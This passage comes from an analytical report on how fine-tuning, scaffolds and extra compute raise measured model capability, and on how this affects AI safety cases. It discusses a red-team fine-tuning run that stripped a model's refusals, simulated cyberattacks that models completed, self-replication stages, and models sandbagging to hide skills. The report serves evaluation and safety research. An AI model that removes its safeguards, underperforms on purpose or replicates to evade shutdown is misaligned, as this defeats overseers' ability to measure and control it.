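| Training examples | Competition problems solved (of 30) | Science questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 11 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 8 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 16 | 58.1 |

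The chosen examples nearly doubled the number of competition problems the model solved. Muennighoff and colleagues then added a simple scaffold that inserted the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop reasoning, which made it continue and raised the score to 17. Voting among up to 64 answers from the original model did not match this result.

The model may already have been able to reason before it was fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues favour this explanation, because the model had probably seen a great deal of reasoning in its original training. Before this fine-tuning, it could already solve 84% of the problems in another mathematics test. By their grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked examples reached the right answer, so the model was probably learning a way of working more than the mathematics. With 59 times as many examples, it solved just one more competition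 problem.

Other results suggest that the model had only part of the skill before fine-tuning. The random and varied sets did much worse, whereas any 1,000 good examples might have worked if they only had to bring out an existing skill. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on 800,000 reasoning examples and reached 72.6% on the same competition, compared with 50% for the model trained on 1,000. Most likely, a few examples brought out what the model could already do, and many more could develop the skill further. The competition has only 30 problems, though, so a difference of one or two means little.

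*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) criticises a different part of the work, the finding that models score higher when they can reason for longer. The paper found this pattern with or without training on worked examples, and attributes it mainly to low scores when reasoning is cut short. This weakens the case for adding "Wait", but it does not explain the rise from 8 to 15.

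The training took only about seven processor-hours. That excludes the far larger cost of building Qwen and Gemini, which other companies had already paid.

### OpenAI's search for a worst case

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are public, so before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

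Researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on computer security puzzles.

The biology version improved on many tests, mostly because it no longer refused and could use the browser. On one set of questions, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so its score didn't measure its knowledge. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline on those questions. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that weakness.

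The version trained on security puzzles barely improved. The original model had never refused these tasks, and web browsing rarely helped. Without hints, neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general problems such as poor time management, misusing tools and giving up too early. The model already had extensive training in such skills, so they were not surprised that training on security puzzles added little.

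Overall, the fine-tuned versions scored below o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, on OpenAI's own tests. On SecureBio's biology tests, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" risk level in either area. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

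This was a much more demanding test than prompting the released model, but it did not establish the most the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that further training on the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more capability. Their scaffolds were also simple, and they cite Incalmo among the systems that suggest better scaffolds could help. A scaffold might reduce failures such as poor time management and giving up early.

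## How much repairs add, what they cost and when they add little

The gain from a repair can vary widely from test to test. Better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar puzzle games by about 80 percentage points at one setting, whereas extra training on security puzzles barely helped OpenAI's open model. Gains on different tests are also hard to compare, because gaining ten points on a biology quiz may take far more progress than gaining ten on a coding test.

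### Measuring a repair in training compute

Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in 2023. The compute-equivalent gain of a repair is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. They chose training compute because models generally improve across many tasks as developers spend more of it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, spent as efficiently as possible, and measure its score without the repair.
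2. Measure the score with the repair, keeping the training compute at C.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that an unrepaired model would need to match the repaired model's score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and a new scaffold raises this to 55%. If similar models without the scaffold need five times the training compute to reach 55%, the scaffold's gain is 5.

C′ is hard to estimate because nobody trains a large model just to measure it. Davidson and colleagues looked for published results in which a small repaired model beat a larger unrepaired one, rather than running their own experiments. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem, and a second model, called a verifier, picked the most promising one. This beat a 175-billion-parameter model working without a verifier. The larger model had taken about 26 times as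 much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

In other cases they assumed that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. One research team improved a verifier by having people mark each step of its training solutions, which raised the score by about 8 points. Using 200 times as much training compute raised it by 20 points, so the better verifier was worth roughly an eightfold increase in compute (200^(8/20) ≈ 8).

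This assumption can be badly wrong. It led to an estimated gain of 1.2 million on one test for a Google model that had extra training on mathematical text and used voting to choose among its own answers. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these figures were implausibly high, and their summary lists the gain from that repair only as "more than 2,000".

### What the 2023 review found

Most of the repairs in the review improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. The examples below give the one-time compute for a repair as a share of the compute used to train the original model, and the compute for each answer as a multiple of the usual amount.

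| Repair | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Retrieval from a large store of text | More than 43 on one set of texts, less on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
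| An agent that explores many possible solutions (LATS) | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A verifier that chooses among 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Labour is an additional cost. For the improved verifier, people had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take more than 1,000 hours even at five seconds a label.

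Running costs varied much more, from no increase to 200 times the usual amount. At the high end, an answer that normally costs one cent would cost $2. That would be too expensive for a free service with millions of users but affordable for someone who needs a single answer.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarized the review in one rule: repairs usually take less than 1% of the original training compute and help about as much as five times more training compute would. But many of the underlying estimates are lower bounds, and each gain applies to particular tests. A calculator may help a model with arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would, but the extra compute would also improve unrelated skills, such as history and French.

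### Why the old figures do not carry over

The estimates come from models such as GPT-3 and from tests that are easy for today's models. Developers have also built several of the repairs into their products. For example, current models reason step by step without a special prompt, so adding one can't produce the same ninefold gain again.

Some of the estimated gains were probably too high even in 2023. The step-by-step estimate compared versions of Google's PaLM model, and Google had trained the largest version on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder for the small one to beat. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models, they found much smaller gains. Researchers may also prefer to publish tests that make their method look good.

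A large gain can mean that extra training compute hardly helps with the task. The calculation is meaningless for many scaffolds, because a bare language model cannot browse the web or save a file no matter how much compute was used to train it. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no figure for many of the scaffolds they described.

The gain can also change with model size, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats it as a function of training compute instead of a single number. If a technique helps large models more than small ones, its measured gain will grow over the years because newer models are larger.

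Davidson and colleagues suspected that when two repairs help with the same task, their combined gain is much smaller than the product of their separate gains, so two repairs worth 20 each would together be worth much less than 400. They had too little data to test this. Later experiments give a better idea of what a repair adds to a model that already has others.

### What METR could add to GPT-4

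In 2024 METR measured how much an outside team could improve a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. The 195 test tasks included fixing faulty servers, copying a simple web game and answering questions using a browser. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens.

METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The basic one had a short prompt and let the model run commands and Python code. Another used OpenAI's format for messages and tool calls. A fuller version added web browsing, vision, file editing and tools for structured reasoning. The most elaborate also had the model generate eight possible actions at every step, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

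| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model, before OpenAI's further training | Basic | 5% (±2) |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 release | Most elaborate | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's further training added about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. The 8-point gain from better scaffolding could have been due to chance. A raw model has learned only to continue text, so it lacks the habit of acting on instructions, which an agent needs. Once OpenAI had trained the model to do this, a better scaffold had less left to repair.

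The comparison probably slightly overstates the benefit of OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get good work out of the raw model. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and most of the tasks were harmless. A developer may have done less to improve a model's performance on dangerous tasks, which would leave others more to gain. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

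The same test included AutoGPT, the best-known attempt of 2023 to turn a chat model into an independent agent with software alone. AutoGPT had GPT-4 list subtasks, put them in order, save them to memory and carry them out, with internet access. In April 2023 it was the top trending project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It seemed to have the parts a long task needs, and Davidson and colleagues wrote that its loop helped GPT-4 stay focused on the overall goal.

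On METR's tasks, AutoGPT did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. METR concluded that slightly different prompts or software can easily make an agent worse. Listing subtasks also helps little when the model often fails at them, and GPT-4 failed most of METR's tasks even in the best scaffold. Davidson and colleagues describe a test of four other agents of the time. The agents could generally do easy jobs such as finding a password in a file system, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet.

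### Large differences between scaffolds

Scaffolds have become much more complex since then. In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records accuracy and cost, to examine how much scaffolds matter. The leaderboard usually runs each model in a general-purpose scaffold and in one built for the particular test.

The choice of test and the money spent together accounted for about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the identity of the scaffold to the calculation explained more of the remaining variation than adding the identity of the model did. The calculation used the log odds of accuracy, a scale on which a rise from 94% to 95% is almost five times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%.

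In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this would equal roughly two years of progress. In 2023, better results often came with much higher running costs, but here a good scaffold could improve results and save money because the model did less unnecessary work.

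The benefits depended on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific programming, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a test of general office and research tasks, switching to a specialised research scaffold helped some models and made others worse. Gundlach and colleagues could not explain the difference but suggest that some scaffolds may work better with small budgets and others with large ones.

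These results are measured against one general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. A weaker baseline would have made the other scaffolds look better. Most of the specialised scaffolds were also tested on only one benchmark, so some may not work as well elsewhere, and it is difficult to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's.

AISI found a more modest gain when it improved its own scaffold. Over two weeks, its researchers rewrote the instructions, improved the tool for running commands and changed the design to suit longer tasks. The same model's success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also needed about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate, so a team with a fixed budget could make nearly eight times as many attempts.

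### More time to work

Sometimes a model fails only because the test stops too early. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far more tokens than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Recent models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones, which often lost track of their work and stopped improving.

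The additional success cost little, since an attempt with the full 50 million tokens averaged about $10. But AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so each further gain took much more computing than the last. If a doubling adds 4 points, raising the budget from 10 million tokens to gain 4 points takes 10 million more, and the next 4 points take another 20 million.

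A useful measure is the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when attempts are short, because few of them finish, and it falls as the budget for each attempt grows. It rises again once most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. Someone planning an attack would look for the budget with the lowest cost per success, while an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do at any price has to test larger budgets.

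Extra tokens help far less with some kinds of work than with others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. They let the models summarise old text and submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
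| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The software tests already allowed large budgets, which left little room for improvement. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but increasing it 600-fold made almost no difference. The mathematics figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

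McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell a model that its answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates the gain in real use, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, whereas in practice somebody would have to recognise that answer among the others. On HealthBench, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

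### When a better scaffold adds almost nothing

The most direct evidence against large gains is a February 2026 test in which METR compared two popular coding products with its own simpler scaffolds. It ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, where copies of the model generate several possible actions and rate them before the system carries one out.

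METR compared time horizons by repeatedly drawing random samples from its results and recalculating the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code and Codex both had longer instructions and more features than a plain loop, and their makers had tuned them for these families of models.

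Some failures came from features that help in ordinary use. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering to do more work, though there was no user. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once followed a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million hardly changed the result.

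The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. It also criticizes METR for not testing these products, but a reply points out that METR has tested them. The two positions are compatible because programmers usually check and correct a coding assistant's work as they go, while METR's tasks leave the model alone from start to finish. A product could greatly improve the work that programmers and models do together without enabling the model to finish longer tasks alone.

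Results on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks, suggest that the advantage of a specialized scaffold can fade. AISI reports that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. For a long time, even the newest model in a minimal scaffold could not match the best agent built on the previous generation. In more recent tests, the gap between the best scaffolds and minimal ones narrowed. AISI does not know whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

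*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found a similar change in published scores on a checked version of the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%, even though it covers two versions of the model. Complicated scaffolds did not reliably beat simple ones.

There are exceptions among recent models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a 9.5-point difference between two scaffolds for Opus 4.5. Removing distractions can also be a repair. In another of the paper's examples, success on a set of agent tasks from the software company Vercel rose from 80% to 100% after the number of tools fell from 15 to two.

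*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of scaffolds on software tasks, found very little difference between them for strong models. It tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode have extra tools for reading, searching and editing files.

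| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the task for 32%. Nearly all the rest was variation from one run to the next. But these models solve almost every task, so no scaffold could have added much. The choice of scaffold still affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and twice as many in mini-swe-agent.

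### A controlled comparison on GAIA

Before collecting any data for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The study then tested five models on 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty, with three attempts planned for each question.

The study compared a ReAct loop with two scaffolds that make the model plan. In one, a planner divides the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews progress. In the other, the model writes a complete plan and then starts afresh to carry it out. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts affected by a software fault.

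| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

The gap between ReAct and the scaffold with a rater shrank from Anthropic's smallest model to its largest on the easier questions, as Starace had predicted, but the largest model had the biggest gap on the harder ones. It scored 56% on those in ReAct and 84% in the scaffold with a rater. Strong models may need little help with easy work but still benefit from help on tasks near the limit of their ability.

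A scaffold that worked best for one model could work badly for another. With a scaffold that planned everything in advance, Gemini scored 86% on the harder questions, the highest score in the study, at the lowest cost per correct answer. Haiku used the same scaffold and got only 22.6% of the easier questions right.

The 28-point gap may not come from planning alone. ReAct had a full web browser and no text editor, while the planning scaffolds had a text editor and a simpler search tool. Starace also switched off private reasoning in every model to control costs. A written plan could partly replace that reasoning, so the gap might be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on. The gap for Opus on the harder questions falls to 14 points if faulty attempts are counted as failures.

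### Why the measurements disagree

Much of the disagreement about how much scaffolds add comes from differences in the baseline. In data from Gundlach and colleagues, Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. In METR's test, Claude Code was no better than a plain loop. The two tests used different tasks, but they also compared Claude Code with different alternatives. METR's loop already let the model run commands, see the results and try again, and METR had experience making it work.

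A repair adds most when the baseline lacks something specific that the task needs. The raw version of GPT-4 did not reliably follow instructions, the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's reasoning, and the models in the Incalmo experiment could not turn a plan into correct commands. In each case, one addition made a large difference. Once a good scaffold supplies the basic tools and memory, further features tend to add a few points or change the cost.

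An experiment with two versions of one model fits this account. *Thomson* (2026) applied a method called Fusion, which uses about four times as much computing per question, to the public model Qwen3.5-397B and raised its average score by 6.1 points. After the researchers trained the model further, Fusion added only 2.0 points. The further-trained model scored slightly higher without Fusion (71.9) than the original did with it (71.2). Training and Fusion had partly repaired the same weaknesses, an overlap that Davidson and colleagues suspected in 2023.

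Training cannot always replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes attempts to train models to match, without a scaffold, another model's performance with one. Models of the same size still performed worse. Larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold running a search can solve problems that a model reasoning only briefly cannot.

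This explanation is useful only if people identify the missing skill before they see how much a repair adds, because only then can it predict the gain. The Incalmo researchers did this by reading records of failed attempts. An evaluator can do the same, and can expect small gains from a scaffold that doesn't address the actual cause of failure.

Average scores can also hide large effects. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score. A new scaffold could therefore make a particular harmful task possible even if the average score does not rise.

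An average across models can also hide how much scaffolds affect each one. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking rules in five scaffolds. Averaged across the models, the scaffolds' scores ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1%. One Qwen model, however, scored 82.1% when it had to search for the rules and 93.6% when the scaffold added a reviewer, while a DeepSeek model showed no detectable effect. The sample was too small to establish firmly that the models differed, but a test of one model would be a poor guide to the others.

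### What makes a weakness cheap to repair

Scaffolds may become cheaper to build as models learn to write them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by stronger models helped the small model GPT-5.4-mini more than those it wrote for itself. The best scaffolds turned regular features of the task into ordinary code, so the small model had less to work out. As with Incalmo, this works when the task has a structure that someone can identify in advance.

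A weakness does not have to meet all four of the conditions that make a repair easier. For example, retrieval can supply a fact that the model does not already hold, and repeated attempts can overcome a low success rate if there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded. The threshold of one half applies to voting, because when more than half of the answers are right, no wrong answer can be more common than the right one.

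| Condition | Cheap to repair | Costly to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Separable from the rest of the job | Another program can do the work from a short request, as with arithmetic | The skill depends on the whole situation, as with judgement |
| Latent in the model | A few examples bring the skill out | The model has to learn it from a large amount of new data |
| Checkable | A program or person can quickly recognise success, as with code that has good tests | Success takes months or expert opinion to confirm |
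| Step success above one half | Repeated votes make mistakes rare | The model usually gives the same wrong answer, so voting confirms it |

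## Safety arguments that rest on what a model cannot do

A company that wants to justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model lacks a dangerous skill has to make an argument that other people can check. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and aviation write such arguments, called safety cases, for their own systems. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, apply the idea to AI and define a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. "Unlikely" means the probability stays below an agreed threshold, such as 0.1%, over a fixed period called the deployment window.

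Arguments that an AI system is safe resemble reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant, nobody has to guard the diamond. Similarly, an inability argument claims that a system is too weak to cause the harm even without restrictions. If the robber is in jail, the diamond is safe only while the jail holds him. Similarly, a control argument relies on monitoring and restrictions to stop a system that could otherwise cause harm. A weakest-link argument is an inability argument that depends on one missing skill.

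The inability argument is the simplest of these. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) says that developers at the time relied largely on it, whether or not they spelled out their reasoning.

### Six premises and how a repair can break them

Clymer and colleagues give the inability argument six premises. Testers, known as a red team, look for ways to cause harm and then design "proxy tasks", which are safe stand-ins for dangerous work. For example, the red team might ask a system basic questions about bioweapons, because asking it to develop one would be reckless.

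| Premise | How a repair could break it |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified ways that users or the system could cause harm if nobody restricted it | A new tool makes possible a method that the red team did not consider |
| A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those plans | A person or program does the part of the plan that the proxy task tests |
| The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning | The system passes with a tool or scaffold that the red team did not supply |
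| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the skills the tasks need | Somebody with better training data gets more out of the model |
| The system stays incapable throughout the deployment window | A customer, the developer or an attacker adds the missing skill after the test |
| The red team is good enough at finding harmful plans compared with users and the system | Outsiders find a much better scaffold |

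The premise that the system will stay incapable is the most vulnerable because it is a prediction about what other people will add later. The red team can support the other premises with careful work. Clymer and colleagues also consider a system that keeps learning during use. It might have hundreds of conversations with biology professors, train on them and work out steps it did not know when it was tested.

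The premise about fine-tuning also has gaps. Fine-tuning has sometimes failed to recover skills that researchers had locked behind a password. It is also a poor test for knowledge that a model could look up, as the filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues could.

Clymer and colleagues expect red teams to miss the best scaffold for any given task, and they suggest two responses. A developer can watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the system if it becomes dangerous, which works only while the weights are secure. If they aren't, the developer has to show a safety margin wide enough that better scaffolds are unlikely to close it.

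One proposal is to measure the safety margin with easier versions of the dangerous task, or with parts of it. If a system can manage only a simple attack on a computer, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that and a real attack. But a single repair may be enough to close even a large gap. In the Incalmo experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 went from failing on most networks to succeeding on most once other software issued the commands for it. Testing the parts separately is more informative than testing an easier version, because it shows whether a system is weak at everything or only at something another program could do.

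Clymer and colleagues think that tests of dangerous capabilities can provide strong evidence, but only for fairly weak systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. They therefore expect developers to rely on inability first and then on control as their systems improve.

### What people could get from a model and what it might do by itself

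A model can become more dangerous because somebody deliberately improves it, or it can behave more dangerously in use than it did in testing without anyone intending it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats these as separate problems that each need their own upper bound.

"Human-bounding elicitation" estimates the most that people could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. A red team stands in for the attackers, so the bound holds if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers. In Redwood's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, both groups can use it, so the red team keeps its advantage as long as it repeats the test.

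This reasoning fails for a model with public weights. The red team would have to stand in for everyone who might later improve the model, and Redwood doubts that a developer could match the whole machine-learning research community.

"Generalization-bounding elicitation" estimates how dangerous a model could become if something it encounters in use unlocks dangerous behaviour. The developer builds a test version meant to be at least as dangerous as the real model would be, often by fine-tuning it on the dangerous task. Redwood worries about deliberate underperformance and more ordinary failures. In one set of AI research tasks, models checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model trained to imitate the experts might do worse than one using its own methods. The test would then underestimate how dangerous the model could become.

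Jaggedness makes this second kind of bound harder to establish. If a model predictably does better on easy problems than on hard ones, a faked weakness stands out. Redwood points out that a model can hide a skill more easily if nobody knows how well it should perform. A model with very uneven abilities has many real weaknesses, so one more may not look suspicious.

Fine-tuning by outsiders mainly threatens the bound on what people could get from the model, because someone has to choose the examples and run the training. Outside scaffolds threaten the same bound. Retrieval and lasting memory threaten both bounds, because an attacker can use them on purpose and they also let a model gather information during ordinary work that it didn't have in the test. Tools also threaten both, especially if the model can write new ones.

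A developer can therefore establish one bound without having evidence for the other. For example, a red team might show that no amateur could use a model to attack a power company, without testing what the same model could do inside the developer's own network with a search tool and months of notes.

### An inability case for cyberattacks

Goemans and colleagues describe how a developer could argue that a model does not create unacceptable cyber risk. They divide this broad claim into narrower ones until a test result or other evidence can support each one. They also list "defeaters", reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

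The argument starts with specific threats, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technically skilled person with no security expertise who uses the model to find or exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks and measures how well attackers at different skill levels do on them. For the argument to hold, the model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a security apprentice, the next level up.

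The developer has to test at least the threats that need the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model cannot help with those, there is unlikely to be another area of high concern. This inference is less reliable for models with uneven abilities than for people, who usually learn easy things first. A model might fail at a simple attack because it cannot operate one program, yet still help with a more sophisticated attack that doesn't need that program.

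Under the template, when testers assess the risk from the most capable attackers, they should give the model tools, build scaffolds and fine-tune it until further effort brings little improvement. They should also follow public leaderboards to learn about new methods. For less capable attackers, the template allows a more limited search.

Goemans and colleagues identify two ways even a thorough search could fall short. Attackers may keep their best improvements secret, and a government may have better training data than the testers, such as a private database of software flaws. In both cases, they propose setting the threshold conservatively, so that a somewhat better score in the real world would still not be dangerous. This protects against a gradual improvement of the expected size, but not against a jump like the one in the Incalmo experiment unless the threshold is extremely low.

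Testers can't prepare proxy tasks for attacks that nobody has imagined. For those attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues admit that harm might happen faster than the developer can respond, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Taking a model offline also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

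### Stronger models or better repairs?

In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to succeed | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
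| Median cost of success | – | $429 | $168 |

Stronger models probably account for most of the change. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time to break into a network that both newer models breached in every completed run. Luck is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The median time and cost both fell by more than half from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Better elicitation might have narrowed the gap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets, which would show whether an older model failed only because it ran out of time.

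A setup error gave the models more access to the company's internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started like an intruder who already had a foothold. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the models could break in from outside. The error does less to explain why one model failed where two others succeeded. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

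The Astra models also formed theories about the network, ran experiments, and built or fixed the tools they needed, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. In 2025, Singer and colleagues had to write Incalmo, the software that turned a model's plan into working commands. A safety argument based on models' poor execution would therefore have failed twice, first when researchers built Incalmo and again when newer models could do more of the work without help.

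The result rules out a general claim that these models cannot attack a well-secured network. Nobody was defending the network, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access. The models also had no internet connection, so they could not look up unfamiliar software. AISI describes the result as a lower bound.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is much weaker evidence that it is safe than the other models' success is that they are dangerous. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest network, but an argument that a model is safe because it can't carry out attacks has to cover the easiest harmful attacks too. A model that cannot break into a well-secured company might still help a beginner attack a badly secured one.

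OpenAI already treats the Astra models as dangerous in cybersecurity, and it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in that area. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access to its security skills. The safety argument for the release is therefore a control argument, which depends on the strength of the safeguards, as Clymer and colleagues expected for more capable systems.

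### Self-replication in separate stages

An inability argument can also concern what a model could do without human help. If a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there, people might struggle to shut it down. AISI's RepliBench divides this ability into components, such as getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's weights, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running.

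In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Models were still weak at the later stages, and that weakness could be enough to stop a model acting alone from replicating, even though the average success rate was rising quickly.

A model's average success rate doesn't show how much protection depends on its weakest stages. Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time on eight early tasks and 7% of the time on three later ones. Its average is 60%, but its chance of completing all three later tasks in a row is about one in 3,000. If a repair raised its success rate on those three to 80%, the average would rise by only 20 points, but the chance of completing all three would rise to about one in two. Evaluators who want to know how much protection is left should look at the later stages separately.

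Safety arguments based on what a model cannot do also need to account for outside help. Keeping a copy running requires long-term reliability, which a scaffold may improve. A person could also rent the machines and restart the copy whenever it failed. Poor performance in the later stages of replication would then show only that the model could not replicate alone. Zero Energy does not establish whether newer models could keep a copy running, because nobody tried to remove them from the network.

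### Two skills a scheming model would need

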